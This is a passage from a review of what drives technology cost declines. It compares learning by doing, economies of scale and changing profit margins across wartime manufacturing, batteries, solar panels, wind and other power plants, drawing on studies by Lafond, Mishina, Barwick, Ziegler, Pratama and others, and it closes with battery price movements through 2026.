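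The estimate from contract prices is less robust. The main regression assumes the same time trend for every branch. When Lafond and colleagues allowed the trend to differ between branches, the estimated effect of experience vanished, but the standard error was so large that the original estimate remained possible. The same change made almost no difference to the estimate from the labour data. In separate regressions for 118 of the labour series, adding a time trend changed most exponents little, unlike in Nordhaus's industries. Even so, the correlation between the exponents with and without the trend was only 0.37, and it fell to 0.16 when they allowed for production before the war.

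Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, while solar panels and batteries go through many generations, and no regression can correct for these differences. Fixed designs make costs easier to compare over time, but they leave out the learning that goes into new designs. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research for each product. Their cost function also assumes that capital and labour grow together, so a plant that bought more machines per worker would appear in the labour data to have learned.

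### Ships, capital and cracked hulls

Research on Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built in their thousands, shows that leaving out capital can seriously distort estimates of learning. An influential study by Rapping (1965) attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to learning by workers and organisations. Thompson (1997), in the working paper *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined the historical records of Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there rose along with capital per worker. Quality, measured by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures, fell at the same time.

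The later journal article of the same name, Thompson (2001), uses investment records from the National Archives and claims, more cautiously, that estimates of learning are sensitive to the inclusion of capital and that part of the yards' rise in productivity came at the expense of quality. Lafond and colleagues read it as showing that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning by doing. Omitted capital and lower quality could also affect their own labour series, five of which cover ships. Their unit costs and contract prices are less exposed to the capital problem, since they should include at least part of the cost of machinery. That is a reason to give the lower learning rates in those two datasets more weight when the question is about total cost.

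### What reduced labour hours on the B-17

Mishina had detailed records of capital, labour and output for Boeing's B-17 plant, but could not use them to separate the effects of scale and experience while production was expanding, because the correlation between current output and cumulative production was 0.966 over the first 31 months. The two stopped moving together after the 1944 cutback, when output fell while cumulative production kept rising. Labour per airframe then rose from 15,316 hours in August to 21,357 in December.

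Mishina compared cumulative production with another measure of experience, the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. A larger exponent in the table means a larger fall in labour hours. The last two regressions also control for capital per hour of labour.

| Predictors | Cumulative production | Current output | Highest output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production alone | 0.472 | – | – |
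| Current output added | 0.291 | 0.371 | – |
| Highest output also added | 0.052 | 0.292 | 0.444 |

In the last row, the effect of cumulative production is too small to distinguish from zero. The measured learning rate of 27.9% drops to about 3.5%, while current output still has a strong effect. This contradicts the wartime averages, which show an effect of experience but not of current output. Lafond and colleagues note that Mishina's rejection of cumulative production does not hold across their data.

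Mishina's account of the factory floor suggests that the effect of current output was not an ordinary economy of scale. Boeing had designed the plant for 75 aircraft a month and had 96% of its wartime investment in place by the end of 1942. At its peak in March 1944, the plant delivered 362 aircraft, although the number of direct workers had peaked two years earlier. Boeing achieved the increase by cutting the average time an aircraft spent in the building from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. Managers divided the airframe into more subassemblies, reduced the number of badly fitting parts and tightened the timing of deliveries between sections. Individual workers' skill is an unlikely explanation, because turnover was high and many workers at the peak had only a year or two of factory experience.

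On this reading, greater efficiency made the higher output possible, a form of reverse causation that the war did not remove. The military decided how many aircraft it wanted, but a plant with a fixed building and workforce could deliver more only by using fewer hours per aircraft. The wartime averages may have some of the same problem, since most factories were working close to capacity.

Mishina's preferred regression drops cumulative production and keeps current output and the highest output reached so far, with exponents of 0.285 and 0.530. It implies that doubling output to a new record reduced labour hours by 43%. If output then halved, hours would rise by 22% but remain 31% below where they started. Most of the saving would remain after output fell, because managers had learned how to run the plant at the higher rate. The estimate depends on a few months in one factory. Boeing was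 also converting the plant to build the B-29 during those months, and the disruption may have raised labour hours by itself.

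## How much of the fall in battery, solar and wind costs came from scale?

Scale accounts for most of the fall in the cost of onshore wind power, mainly because turbines became about 100 times as large. Its share is smaller for lithium-ion cells, at about 30% in one detailed estimate. Only a quarter of that 30% comes from larger cell factories, and the rest depends on assumptions about why materials got cheaper. For solar modules, scale became more important after 2001, as factories grew much larger.

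These estimates are hard to compare because researchers define scale differently. Some count only the size of a factory, while others also include the size of a wind turbine or a solar park, or discounts on materials. Researchers may therefore attribute the same cost reduction to either scale or learning, depending on their definition.

### Subsidies as outside shocks to demand

In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) use electric-car subsidies as a source of changes in production that did not result from changes in cost, much as Lafond and colleagues used military orders. A battery maker gains experience when its customers sell more cars, and governments subsidised some cars much more than others. The American subsidy rose with battery size, from $2,500 to a maximum of $7,500, and the Chinese subsidy rose in steps with driving range.

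From January 2016 to June 2019, China also restricted its subsidies to cars with batteries from approved makers, all of which were Chinese. Among the electric car models sold in China, the share with Chinese batteries rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019.

If experience lowers cost, battery makers whose customers received generous subsidies should have cut their costs faster than other makers. This comparison reduces the problem of reverse causation, in which lower costs lead to more production.

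Barwick and colleagues had annual sales and prices for electric car models in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, covering about 95% of world sales, and knew which company supplied each model's battery. Battery costs are trade secrets, so they inferred them from car prices:

1. They estimated how strongly buyers respond to price, which indicates how far carmakers can set prices above their costs. On average, a 1% price increase reduced a model's sales by about 3.5%.
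2. They modelled how carmakers and battery makers bargain, to estimate the battery maker's profit margin.
3. They subtracted the carmaker's margin from the price of each car and used a regression to divide the rest between the battery maker's margin, the cost of the battery and the cost of the rest of the car.

The regression assumes that the cost of a battery is its capacity in kilowatt-hours multiplied by

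cost per kWh = c × E^(−b) + d × t + k × log K + effects of chemistry and lithium prices

Here E is the number of cars the maker has already supplied with batteries, t is time in years and K is the capacity of the maker's median plant. The experience exponent b and the constants c, d and k come from the data.

The regression uses each battery maker's experience as predicted from outside circumstances, instead of its actual experience. Barwick and colleagues predicted each car model's sales from its features and subsidy, then multiplied them by the probability that the carmaker would choose a particular battery maker. That probability depends on China's restriction and on which companies already worked together at the start of the period, among other things. They then added up the results for all models and past years to get the battery maker's predicted experience.

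This works only if subsidies are unrelated to hidden changes in battery makers' costs. That is plausible for subsidies in Norway or the United States, which did not favour particular battery makers. It is less plausible for China's restriction, because officials may have protected domestic makers partly because they expected those makers to improve quickly.

### Adding time and plant size

Barwick and colleagues added controls one at a time. The table shows the results from the January 2025 version of their paper, with standard errors in brackets. Every row already controls for battery chemistry, lithium prices, car features, and fixed differences between countries, car brands, battery makers and years.

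| Controls in the regression | Experience exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those listed above | 0.203 (0.048) | 13.1% |
| Time trend added | 0.135 (0.044) | 8.9% |
| Plant capacity also added | 0.137 (0.045) | 9.1% |
| Carmaker's experience also added | 0.113 (0.052) | 7.5% |

The time trend accounts for three-quarters of the total fall in the exponent. Adding plant capacity makes almost no difference, which suggests that differences in plant size between makers did not inflate the learning rate in the second row. Scale could still have had a large effect on cost. If all makers built larger plants at the same time, the time trend would already have absorbed much of the saving.

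The estimated effect of plant capacity is also unstable. In the third row of the table, doubling the size of a maker's median plant raises battery cost by about $17 per kilowatt-hour, although this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the fourth row, it lowers cost by $54. The two regressions differ only in whether they include the carmaker's experience in building electric cars, which should have little to do with the savings from a large battery plant.

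The learning rate is uncertain. A 95% range around the final exponent corresponds to learning rates of about 1% to 14%. This includes the estimates in other versions of the paper, which are 8.6% in a seminar notice, EPIC's *Hyuk-soo Kwon, University of Chicago* (2024), and 9.2% in the revised abstract by Barwick and colleagues.

Other modelling choices affect the learning rate less. When Barwick and colleagues varied battery makers' assumed bargaining power from none to parity with carmakers, the learning rate stayed between 6.7% and 8.7%. Controlling for each maker's patents barely changed the learning rate but reduced the time trend, so some of the apparent progress over time came from research by individual makers.

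The paper divides up the fall in battery prices from 2014 to 2020 by calculating what prices would have been with the time trend alone, then adding the effect of learning. In the January version, the time trend accounts for 39.9% of the fall and learning for 35.5%. The remaining quarter comes from larger plants and changes in chemistry and the cost of materials. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the revised version by Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), gives 34% for industry-wide technology, 42% for learning and the rest for the same other causes.

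The January figures can be converted into dollars using the time trend of $32 per kilowatt-hour a year, or $192 over six years. If that is 39.9% of the fall, the whole fall was about $480, with about $170 due to learning and about $120 due to other causes. At $54 per doubling of plant size, just over two doublings would explain that $120. On these estimates, scale could account for up to about a quarter of the fall, or more if other changes, such as more expensive materials, pushed costs up.

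### Why the rate is lower than industry-wide estimates

Industry-wide learning rates for lithium-ion cells are near 19%, about twice the rate that Barwick and colleagues report. The industry-wide figures are measured learning rates, which include every cause of lower cost, while Barwick and colleagues estimate a partial learning rate, which includes only the effect of a company's own experience.

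Some learning spreads from one company to another as engineers change jobs, manufacturers copy each other's methods, and equipment suppliers use what they learn from one customer to build better machines for the next. If this knowledge reaches every manufacturer at about the same time, the saving appears in the time trend rather than in differences between manufacturers.

Suppose that every maker's experience doubles each year, and that each doubling lowers a maker's cost by 7.5% through its own learning and by another 10% through what it learns from the rest of the industry. A regression with a time trend will give a learning rate of 7.5% and exogenous progress of 10% a year, while an industry-wide curve will give a learning rate of about 17%. In this example, the industry-wide rate better predicts the effect of doubling world production, and the "exogenous" progress would slow if production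 slowed.

Barwick and colleagues tried to measure this shared learning. They estimated that a battery made by a rival in the same country gives a company only 4.4% as much useful experience as one it makes itself, but the estimate is very imprecise. They could not estimate learning from worldwide production, because it rose too steadily to separate its effect from the time trend. The 39.9% share for the time trend may therefore include some shared learning, as well as economies of scale at the battery makers' suppliers. This makes it an upper estimate of exogenous progress, unless other parts of the model are wrong.

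The formula above also differs from an ordinary experience curve in how it applies the learning rate. An ordinary curve applies it to the whole cost, but the formula applies it only to the first term, c × E^(−b), and adds the other terms separately. Barwick and colleagues put this first term at about $750 per kilowatt-hour for the leading Chinese makers in 2014 and $550 for the leading Japanese ones, a gap that the Chinese makers had closed by 2020. If the term had fallen to $400 and the other terms brought the total cost down to $200, doubling experience would save 7.5% of $400, or $30, which is 15% of the total cost. The 7.5% rate can therefore understate how much total cost falls when a maker's experience doubles.

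Finally, the study measures experience by the number of cars rather than by kilowatt-hours of battery capacity. The average battery in a fully electric car grew from 30 to 50 kilowatt-hours between 2013 and 2020, so the capacity produced grew faster than the number of cars. Using capacity would probably have given a lower learning rate, as it did for small cells.

Even a modest learning rate makes subsidies more effective, because higher sales make batteries cheaper and cheaper batteries raise sales further. In simulations using the January estimates, subsidies raised electric car sales by 30% when experience had no effect on battery costs and by about 51% when it lowered them.

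### Taking the cost of a cell apart

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, used an engineering method that needs no regression on experience. They wrote an equation for the cost of a battery cell, put in typical values for two periods, and calculated how much each change had saved. They considered only 18650 cells (cylinders about 18 millimetres wide and 65 long) designed to store as much energy as possible. Keeping the size and purpose fixed makes the two periods easier to compare.

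The equation adds up four groups of costs and divides by the energy that the cell stores:

- the electrodes and the electrolyte, the liquid between them
- the metal foils and the separator, which keeps the electrodes apart
- the can and other hardware
- plant costs, such as labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment

Ziegler and colleagues used data from about 280 references to estimate that a battery cell cost about $810 per kilowatt-hour in 1995–2000 and $210 in 2010–2015. Their estimates allow for wasted materials and rejected cells.

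Dividing this $600 fall among its causes is difficult because many things changed at once. Suppose a battery once needed 10 kilograms of a material at $10 per kilogram, and now needs 5 kilograms at $8. The cost of the material has fallen from $100 to $40. If the quantity changed first, using less material saved $50 and the lower price saved $10. If the price changed first, using less material saved $40 and the lower price saved $20.

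The method avoids choosing an order. For a cost that is a product of several factors and changes from C₁ to C₂, it calculates

contribution of a factor = L × ln(later value / earlier value)

where L = (C₂ − C₁) / ln(C₂/C₁)

In the example, L is about $65.50. Halving the quantity changes the cost by 65.5 × ln(0.5), or about −$45, and the lower price changes it by 65.5 × ln(0.8), or about −$15. Together they account for the full $60 saving.

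Applied to the whole cell, the method gives these results:

| Change between the two periods | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| More charge in a cell of the same size | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Other cheaper materials and hardware | about 21% |
| Fuller use of the cell's charge capacity | 9.5% |
| Larger plants | 7.6% |
| Other reductions in plant costs | 6.3% |
| Less waste | 2% |
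| Larger area of foil | −2.5% |

The figure for larger plants can be checked by hand. Plant costs fell from about $200 to $43 per kilowatt-hour, so L is about $102. The typical plant grew from 27 million to 120 million cells a year. Ziegler and colleagues assume that plant costs per cell fall with the 0.30 power of plant size. The contribution is therefore 102 × 0.30 × ln(120/27), or about $46, which is 7.6% of $600.

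The exponent of 0.30 comes from BatPaC, an engineering model of battery manufacturing, not from the accounts of real plants. It implies that doubling a plant's size cuts plant costs per cell by 19%. Plant costs make up a fifth to a quarter of a cell's total cost, so the total falls by 4% to 5%. In the cost function used earlier, this corresponds to returns to scale of about 1.06 to 1.07, between the two rough estimates for solar factories. Returns to scale in this range raise the measured learning rate by less than one percentage point in the earlier example of a three-year surge.

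### From technical changes to research, scale and learning

Ziegler and colleagues then assigned each technical change to a broader cause. They attributed changes in the design and composition of the cell to research and development, because such changes usually need a laboratory or a pilot production line. They attributed reductions in waste to learning by doing, and increases in plant size to economies of scale. Research and development accounts for about 54% of the fall in cost, economies of scale for nearly 30%, learning by doing for 2% and other causes for 14%.

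Larger cell plants account for only 7.6 percentage points of scale's share, and cheaper materials and hardware account for the other 22 or so. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that bulk production and purchasing had lowered the price of materials whose composition had hardly changed, such as the electrolyte. They split the fall in the price of active cathode materials, which store the lithium, equally between scale, research and other causes such as metal prices. These choices are reasonable, but they are judgements about suppliers whose costs the study did not examine directly.

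To test these estimates, Ziegler and colleagues took the price changes whose causes were least certain and assigned each entirely to one cause or another. Research remained the largest cause in nearly every combination, and scale usually came second. The figures for plant costs are less certain. When the researchers varied the underlying data, the combined share of larger plants and other reductions in plant costs ranged from 1% to 26%, with a central estimate of 14%.

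The study also covers less of the history than its dates suggest. Cylindrical cells sold for an average of $2,140 per kilowatt-hour in 1995–2000, far above the estimated cost of $810. Ziegler and colleagues note that much of their early data comes from close to 2000, when the average price was about $990. From 2000 to the early 2010s, the price and the estimated cost both fell by about 74%. The results therefore describe this later period best and do little to explain why prices fell so steeply in the 1990s.

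Scale may have mattered more since then. A plant making 120 million of these cells a year produces about 1.3 gigawatt-hours of capacity. Barwick and colleagues list Panasonic and Tesla's Nevada plant at 35 gigawatt-hours, about 27 times as much. If the 0.30 exponent held over that range, this growth would cut plant costs from $43 to about $16 per kilowatt-hour. But such large plants were unusual. In the same study's data for 2013 to 2020, the median plant of a battery maker had an average capacity of about 1 gigawatt-hour.

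### Why one study finds 20 times as much learning as another

Learning accounts for 42% of the fall in cost in the revised study of car batteries and for 2% in the study of small cells. Most of this difference probably comes from what the researchers counted as learning.

| | Barwick and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Batteries for electric cars | Small cylindrical cells |
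| Period | 2013 to 2020 | Late 1990s to early 2010s |
| Learning | Any fall in cost caused by a maker's own past production | Improvements from routine manufacturing, mainly less waste |
| Scale | Capacity of a maker's median plant | Larger plants and bulk production or purchase of materials |
| Share due to learning | 35.5% (January), 42% (revised) | 2% |

Suppose a battery maker notices a recurring fault, tests a new electrode coating on a pilot line and then adopts it. Barwick and colleagues would count the saving as learning if makers with more past production made more such improvements. Ziegler and colleagues would count it as research because it needed a pilot line. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow definition of learning is one reason they attribute a low share of the cost decline to it, and that Japanese companies, which made most of the early cells, closely combined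 research with production.

Comparing typical plants in two periods also misses what happens when a new plant opens. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, 89% of cathode material ended up in cells in the late 1990s and 92% in the early 2010s, so reducing waste could have saved little between those periods. But Barwick and colleagues report that the Nevada plant scrapped 80% to 90% of its output when it started in 2017, and took years to reduce this to 15%. A plant uses enough material for nearly seven cells to make one good cell at a scrap rate of 85%, compared with about 1.2 at 15%. An industry that is rapidly opening new plants still has a lot of scrap to eliminate, and a surge in demand could raise its average cost for a time.

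The 54% of the fall attributed to research may have depended partly on growing sales. Ziegler and colleagues combine public and private research, and they expect policies that expand the market to encourage companies to do more research. Their method identifies which technical changes lowered cost, but it cannot determine how many of these changes companies would have made in a smaller market. Barwick and colleagues' method is better suited to that question, although it leaves out research that benefits all makers at once.

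### Solar modules

Kavlak and colleagues had earlier applied the same engineering method to solar modules. According to Ziegler and colleagues' summary of the results, research contributed most to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001, followed by economies of scale, the same order as for battery cells. Learning by doing contributed much less. Scale became more important after 2001. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that batteries might follow the same path, but caution that two technologies are too few to establish a general pattern.

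The growth of solar factories helps explain the change. With the exponent of 0.27 that Kavlak and colleagues assume, the 77-fold growth of the typical factory between 2001 and 2012 would by itself have cut a module's plant-related costs by 69%. An exponent of 0.20 would give a 58% cut. The 4.4-fold growth of the typical battery plant would have cut plant costs per cell by 36%. Plant-related costs also make up a larger share of the total for modules than for cells, so scale affected more of a module's cost.

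### Larger turbines, solar parks and coal plants

A solar module is only part of a solar park, and a power plant can benefit from scale outside the factory. Pratama and colleagues estimate the effects of unit size, such as the capacity of a turbine, and project size, measured as the number of units built together. Their model is

cost per kW = constant × N^(−a) × U^(−u) × P^(−p) × penalty

N is the cumulative number of units, U is the size of a unit and P is the number of units in a project. The penalty applies when makers increase sizes faster than their experience allows.

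The table compares the model with an ordinary experience curve based on cumulative capacity.

| Technology | Learning rate, capacity alone | Learning rate, sizes separated | Fall per doubling of unit size | Fall per doubling of project size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 8.9% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Utility solar | 27.3% | 22.1% | – | 21.5% |
| Concentrated solar | 14.6% | 18.8% | 2.7% | 19.9% |
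| Coal | 7.6% | 14.1% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Offshore wind | −6.8% | −27.5% | 47.5% | 0% |

(Utility solar means large parks of solar panels that supply the grid. Pratama and colleagues assume a constant panel size of 300 watts, so they do not estimate an effect of unit size. Concentrated solar plants use mirrors to collect heat.)

For onshore wind, larger turbines account for 74% of the change in cost. Each doubling of turbine size cuts cost by 13.5%, so a 100-fold increase, which is between six and seven doublings, cuts it by about 62%. Building more turbines of the same size would have saved much less. Turbine size matters more than project size because about 80% of a wind farm's cost goes on the turbines, their foundations and their installation, while only about 13% goes on things that turbines can share, such as access roads and electrical connections.

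Modules make up 18% to 50% of the cost of a solar park, and a larger park can spread much of the rest over more panels. This is why separating out the effect of project size lowers the estimated learning rate for utility solar from 27.3% to 22.1%.

### Why removing scale can raise the learning rate

Separating out the effect of unit size almost doubles coal's learning rate, from 7.6% to 14.1%. This seems odd, because larger units should have lowered costs and so inflated the original rate. Part of the explanation is that Pratama and colleagues count units instead of capacity.

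Suppose that the cumulative number of units doubles n times and unit size doubles m times. Cumulative capacity then doubles roughly n + m times. If there is no penalty and project size does not matter, the exponent from an ordinary experience curve is approximately

(n × a + m × u) / (n + m)

The ordinary learning exponent is a weighted average of the separate exponents for learning, a, and unit size, u. The ordinary learning rate should therefore lie between the two separate rates. For onshore wind it does, at 8.9%, compared with separate rates of 4.7% and 13.5%. Removing the effect of scale lowers the learning rate if larger units reduce cost more per doubling than repetition does, and raises it if they reduce cost less.

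Coal's ordinary learning rate of 7.6% is below both of its separate rates, 14.1% and 13.5%, because in the model, costs rose when unit sizes increased too quickly. Much of the growth in coal capacity came from larger units, but this penalty offset much of their savings. The ordinary curve counts that growth as extra experience even though it did little to reduce cost, so its learning rate is too low.

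The result depends on the model's assumption that increasing size too rapidly cancels the savings from scale. Other causes, such as new pollution controls fitted at the same time, could also have made large coal units more expensive than expected. The model would then wrongly attribute the extra cost to growth in size.

### What remains inside these learning rates

The separated rates still measure more than learning by doing. Pratama and colleagues include economies of scale in factories and supply chains in the learning rate. Their model also has no time trend, so the rate includes exogenous progress too. The 22.1% for utility solar therefore includes the savings from larger module factories but not those from larger solar parks.

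A rough calculation suggests that factory size explains only a little of the 22.1% learning rate for solar parks. By Kavlak and colleagues' figures, doubling the size of a factory lowers the cost of a module by about 6%. Modules make up 18% to 50% of the cost of a solar park, so this saves 1% to 3% on the whole park. If factory size doubled as often as the cumulative number of panels, removing its effect would lower the learning rate to about 20% or 21%. The calculation leaves out discounts on materials and economies of scale at suppliers, so the true reduction could be larger. Exogenous progress could account for much of the rest, as the time trend did for car batteries.

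Changes in where companies build can also distort the learning rate. The rate of −27.5% for offshore wind implies that each doubling in the number of turbines raised cost per kilowatt by about 28%. Pratama and colleagues attribute this mainly to companies using up shallow sites near the coast and moving into deeper water. Turbines grew larger over the same period, so the regression cannot easily separate the two effects, and neither −27.5% nor 47.5% is reliable alone.

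The same problem affects early nuclear power. An ordinary experience curve for plants before 1967 gives a learning rate of 21.1%. When the effects of unit size and the number of units per project are separated out, the learning rate becomes −11.7%, meaning that cost rises with experience. Doubling unit size appears to cut cost by 42.6%, and doubling the number of units in a project by 38.4%. A forecaster would therefore expect costs to fall quickly if they assumed that reactors could keep growing, but to rise if they assumed that reactors had reached their maximum size.

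Pratama and colleagues show that their model fits past costs more closely than an ordinary experience curve. This is weak support for the model, since adding adjustable parameters nearly always improves the fit. More usefully, they repeated the estimates for different historical periods and found that the effects of unit and project size were fairly stable, while the learning rates varied more and changed sign for some technologies. They suggest that savings from size depend largely on physical factors, such as the amount of material needed, whereas regulations, exchange rates and material prices affect the measured learning rate.

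## Do prices follow costs when demand surges?

Most studies fit learning rates to selling prices because cost records are scarce. Besides the cost of production, a price includes taxes and the profit margins of the maker and its suppliers. Over several decades, the difference between price and cost may not matter much, because companies cannot sell below cost indefinitely and competition usually limits their margins. But when demand rises rapidly for a few years, price and cost can move in opposite directions.

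### The price umbrella and the shakeout

In 1968 the Boston Consulting Group described how price and cost typically diverge. As the International Energy Agency (IEA) explains in *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000), a new product goes through four phases:

1. The first maker sells below cost to establish a market.
2. Its cost drops below the price, but it keeps the price high to earn back its investment. This "price umbrella" also shelters new rivals whose costs are higher. The price typically falls by 10% or less per doubling of cumulative production.
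3. The rivals learn to produce more cheaply, and the gap between price and cost becomes too wide to last. In the shakeout that follows, the price falls faster than cost, typically by about 40% per doubling.
4. The price settles and falls in parallel with cost.

In *The Experience Curve Reviewed* (1974), Henderson lists three possible triggers for the shakeout: an aggressive new entrant that accepts a modest margin, rivals that grow fast enough to take all the new sales, and a recession that leaves the industry with too much capacity. Not every product goes through a shakeout. Henderson reports that the prices of gas ranges and PVC stayed nearly flat and then fell steeply, while those of crushed limestone and integrated circuits fell steadily along with costs.

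Suppose unit cost starts at $100 and falls 20% with every doubling. The maker first raises its price from 1.1 to 1.5 times cost, and competition then forces the price back to 1.1 times cost.

| Period | Unit cost | Price | Learning rate measured from price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, two doublings | $100 to $64 | $110 to $96 | 6.6% |
| Shakeout, two doublings | $64 to $41 | $96 to $45 | 31.5% |
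| Whole cycle, four doublings | $100 to $41 | $110 to $45 | 20.0% |

If the ratio of price to cost goes from R₁ to R₂ over n doublings, the exponent measured from prices is

b + ln(R₁/R₂) / (n × ln 2)

During the shakeout, the second term is 0.224, which would have given a learning rate of 14% even if cost had not fallen at all. The term shrinks as the record gets longer. Over ten doublings, the same fall in margins would raise the measured rate only from 20% to 22.4%.

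The IEA finds this pattern in the prices of two energy technologies. The figures below are learning rates.

| Product | Before the shakeout | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, 1976–1996 | 16% | 47% | 21% |
| Brazilian ethanol, 1978–1995 | 10% | 53% | 22% |

A third case is combined-cycle gas plants, whose price rose until 1991 and then fell by 26% per doubling. The IEA infers that their underlying cost was falling by only about 10%. Alberth's forecasts of the cost of becoming competitive were wrong by a factor of ten for two technologies, ethanol and gas plants, and changing margins may be part of the reason.

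These cases are more useful for explaining past prices than for predicting the next shakeout, since a price curve is easy to divide into phases once its shape is known. The IEA also acknowledges that changes in manufacturing may have contributed to the bends in the solar curve. It warns analysts not to draw any conclusion about cost from a bend in a price curve.

### Shortage and glut in solar panels

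A surge in demand can produce the same flat and then steep price curve even without a dominant company holding the price up. Demand grows faster than companies can build factories, so prices rise. High prices attract investment, but the new factories take years to build and many open at about the same time. If their combined capacity exceeds demand, prices fall towards cost or below it.

Solar panel prices hardly fell between 2005 and 2008, even though annual shipments roughly quadrupled. *Source of Cost Reduction in Solar Photovoltaics* (Pillai and Cruz, 2013) describes how new subsidies in many countries increased demand for polysilicon, the purified silicon from which most panels are made. A polysilicon plant takes more than two years to build on average, so supply fell behind and the price of polysilicon jumped. Once new plants opened, polysilicon became cheaper, and panel prices dropped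 quickly through 2011, when the data end.

A single expensive material can bend the curve this way even while other costs fall steadily. Suppose a panel needs 8 grams of polysilicon per watt, and its other costs start at $2.50 per watt and fall 20% per doubling. If polysilicon rises from $40 to $100 per kilogram over two doublings, the total falls only from $2.82 to $2.40 per watt, a learning rate of about 8%. If polysilicon returns to $40 over the next two doublings, the total falls to $1.34, a learning rate of about 25%. Accurate cost records from panel makers would show the same bend, because their costs include the polysilicon makers' profits.

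Pillai and Cruz had both costs and prices for up to 15 panel makers. In a simple regression, cumulative output had a strong effect on cost. That effect and the effect of scale both became statistically insignificant once they controlled for the polysilicon price, whether the company was Chinese, technical improvements, and investment across the industry. But the technical improvements were higher panel efficiency and lower use of polysilicon per watt, which companies may have achieved through experience, so controlling for them could hide some learning. In *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve by incorporation of input price changes* (2011), a regression with input prices and scale still showed learning in years when panel prices had stopped falling.

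By 2011 the industry had too many solar panel factories. In *Relating Product Prices to Long-Run Marginal Cost*, Reichelstein and Sahoo (2016) used the accounts of ten manufacturers, with about 35% of the market, to estimate the price that would have covered the full cost of a panel, including an adequate return on factories and equipment. Price and cost stayed close until early 2011, except during the polysilicon shortage. The average price then fell by 40% in 2011, and it was significantly below cost in six of the eight quarters of 2012 and 2013.

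Companies kept selling at a loss because they had already paid for their factories. At the end of 2013, the full cost was $0.82 per watt. By Reichelstein and Sahoo's figures, about $0.18 of this was for equipment and buildings, and a company could not recover that money by closing a factory. A manufacturer was therefore better off running its factory at any price above the remaining $0.64, and probably at somewhat lower prices, since some of the $0.64 was also unavoidable.

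The glut explains only part of the price collapse, because full cost also fell, from $1.75 per watt in early 2011 to $0.82 at the end of 2013. Reichelstein and Sahoo estimate that the cost of materials, labour and overheads fell by 38% per doubling, nearly twice the long-run rate for prices. A forecaster who attributed the whole price drop to temporary overcapacity would have been too pessimistic. But the 38% is based on only six years of data, which include the end of the polysilicon shortage, so extending it far into the future would be risky.

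### Battery prices from 2022 to 2026

Battery prices have risen twice in recent years. Electric car sales grew by 50% in 2021, according to LeVine's *Do EV Battery Costs Truly No Longer Matter?* in The Information. Tesla then raised its prices twice within months, citing the cost of supplies. In 2022 the average battery pack price rose for the first time since BloombergNEF began its annual survey in 2010. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) attributes the 2022 rise to a spike in raw material costs.

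The price of lithium then collapsed. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* reports that it was still about 70% below its 2022 peak in early 2026, even after more than doubling in a year. This implies that it was at least 85% below the peak in early 2025.

Battery makers built more cell factories than they needed. Energy-Storage.news reports that the average battery pack price fell by 20% in 2024, to $115 per kilowatt-hour, and by 8% in 2025, to $108. BloombergNEF attributed the 2025 fall, which came despite higher metal prices, partly to overcapacity and intense competition. In China, the average fell by 13% to $84, and McKerracher, BloombergNEF's head of clean transport, cites overcapacity there too. The switch to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which are cheaper because they contain no nickel or cobalt, also lowered prices.

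The price of battery packs for stationary storage, such as grid backup, fell 45% in 2025, to $70, according to ESS News' *BNEF*. At the industry's long-run learning rate of about 19%, cumulative production would have had to grow about sevenfold in a year to produce that drop. Experience can therefore explain only a small part of the price drop.

In December 2025 BloombergNEF expected the glut to lower the average price by another 3% in 2026, to $105 (EVXL, *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts*, 2025), but the price rose. The survey published on 1 December 2026 gives these averages, with changes adjusted for inflation.

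| Packs | Price in 2026, per kWh | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All packs | $117 | +5% |
| Stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| Electric cars | $104 | +2% |
| China | $88 | +2% |
| North America | $145 | +16% |
| Europe | $130 | −4% |

The largest price increase was in the segment where demand surged. BloombergNEF estimated that global energy storage deployments would grow 45% in 2026 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*). LFP cells became scarce and materials more expensive, and by September Chinese makers were raising their prices for storage cells (Xiao, 2026, *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes*). Because prices rose while experience grew quickly, an analyst using only the 2026 change would calculate a negative learning rate.

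Government policy also raised prices. In North America, prices rose mainly because of tariffs and the expense of moving production there. In *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Lu (2026) lists a cut in China's export tax rebate from 9% to 6% in April and a new 2% Chinese consumption tax in September. Such tariffs and taxes make batteries more expensive for buyers even if manufacturing has become more efficient.

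Higher prices did not necessarily mean higher profits. CATL, one of the makers raising its prices, had its lowest quarterly profit margin in nearly two years, according to an October headline on Yicai. Rising material costs could explain both the higher prices and the low margin. Those costs have since eased. Lu quotes an executive at Envision, a Chinese energy company, who puts lithium carbonate at about 80,000 yuan per tonne, down from a high of about 210,000. He estimates that this could reduce the cost of a storage system by more than 15%, but expects manufacturers to keep part of the saving as profit, in which case prices would fall by less than costs.

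Supply is already responding. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that General Motors, Tesla and two Korean cell makers have shifted US production from car batteries to storage batteries. BloombergNEF expects average prices to fall again in 2027. Its analyst Evelina Stoikou told Kothari that prices peaked in early 2026, and that imbalances between supply and demand rarely change the trend over five or ten years. The long record supports this so far. Prices fell by about 16% a year from 2010 to 2025, or about 15% a year if the 2026 rise is included.

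### Ways to correct for margins and shortages

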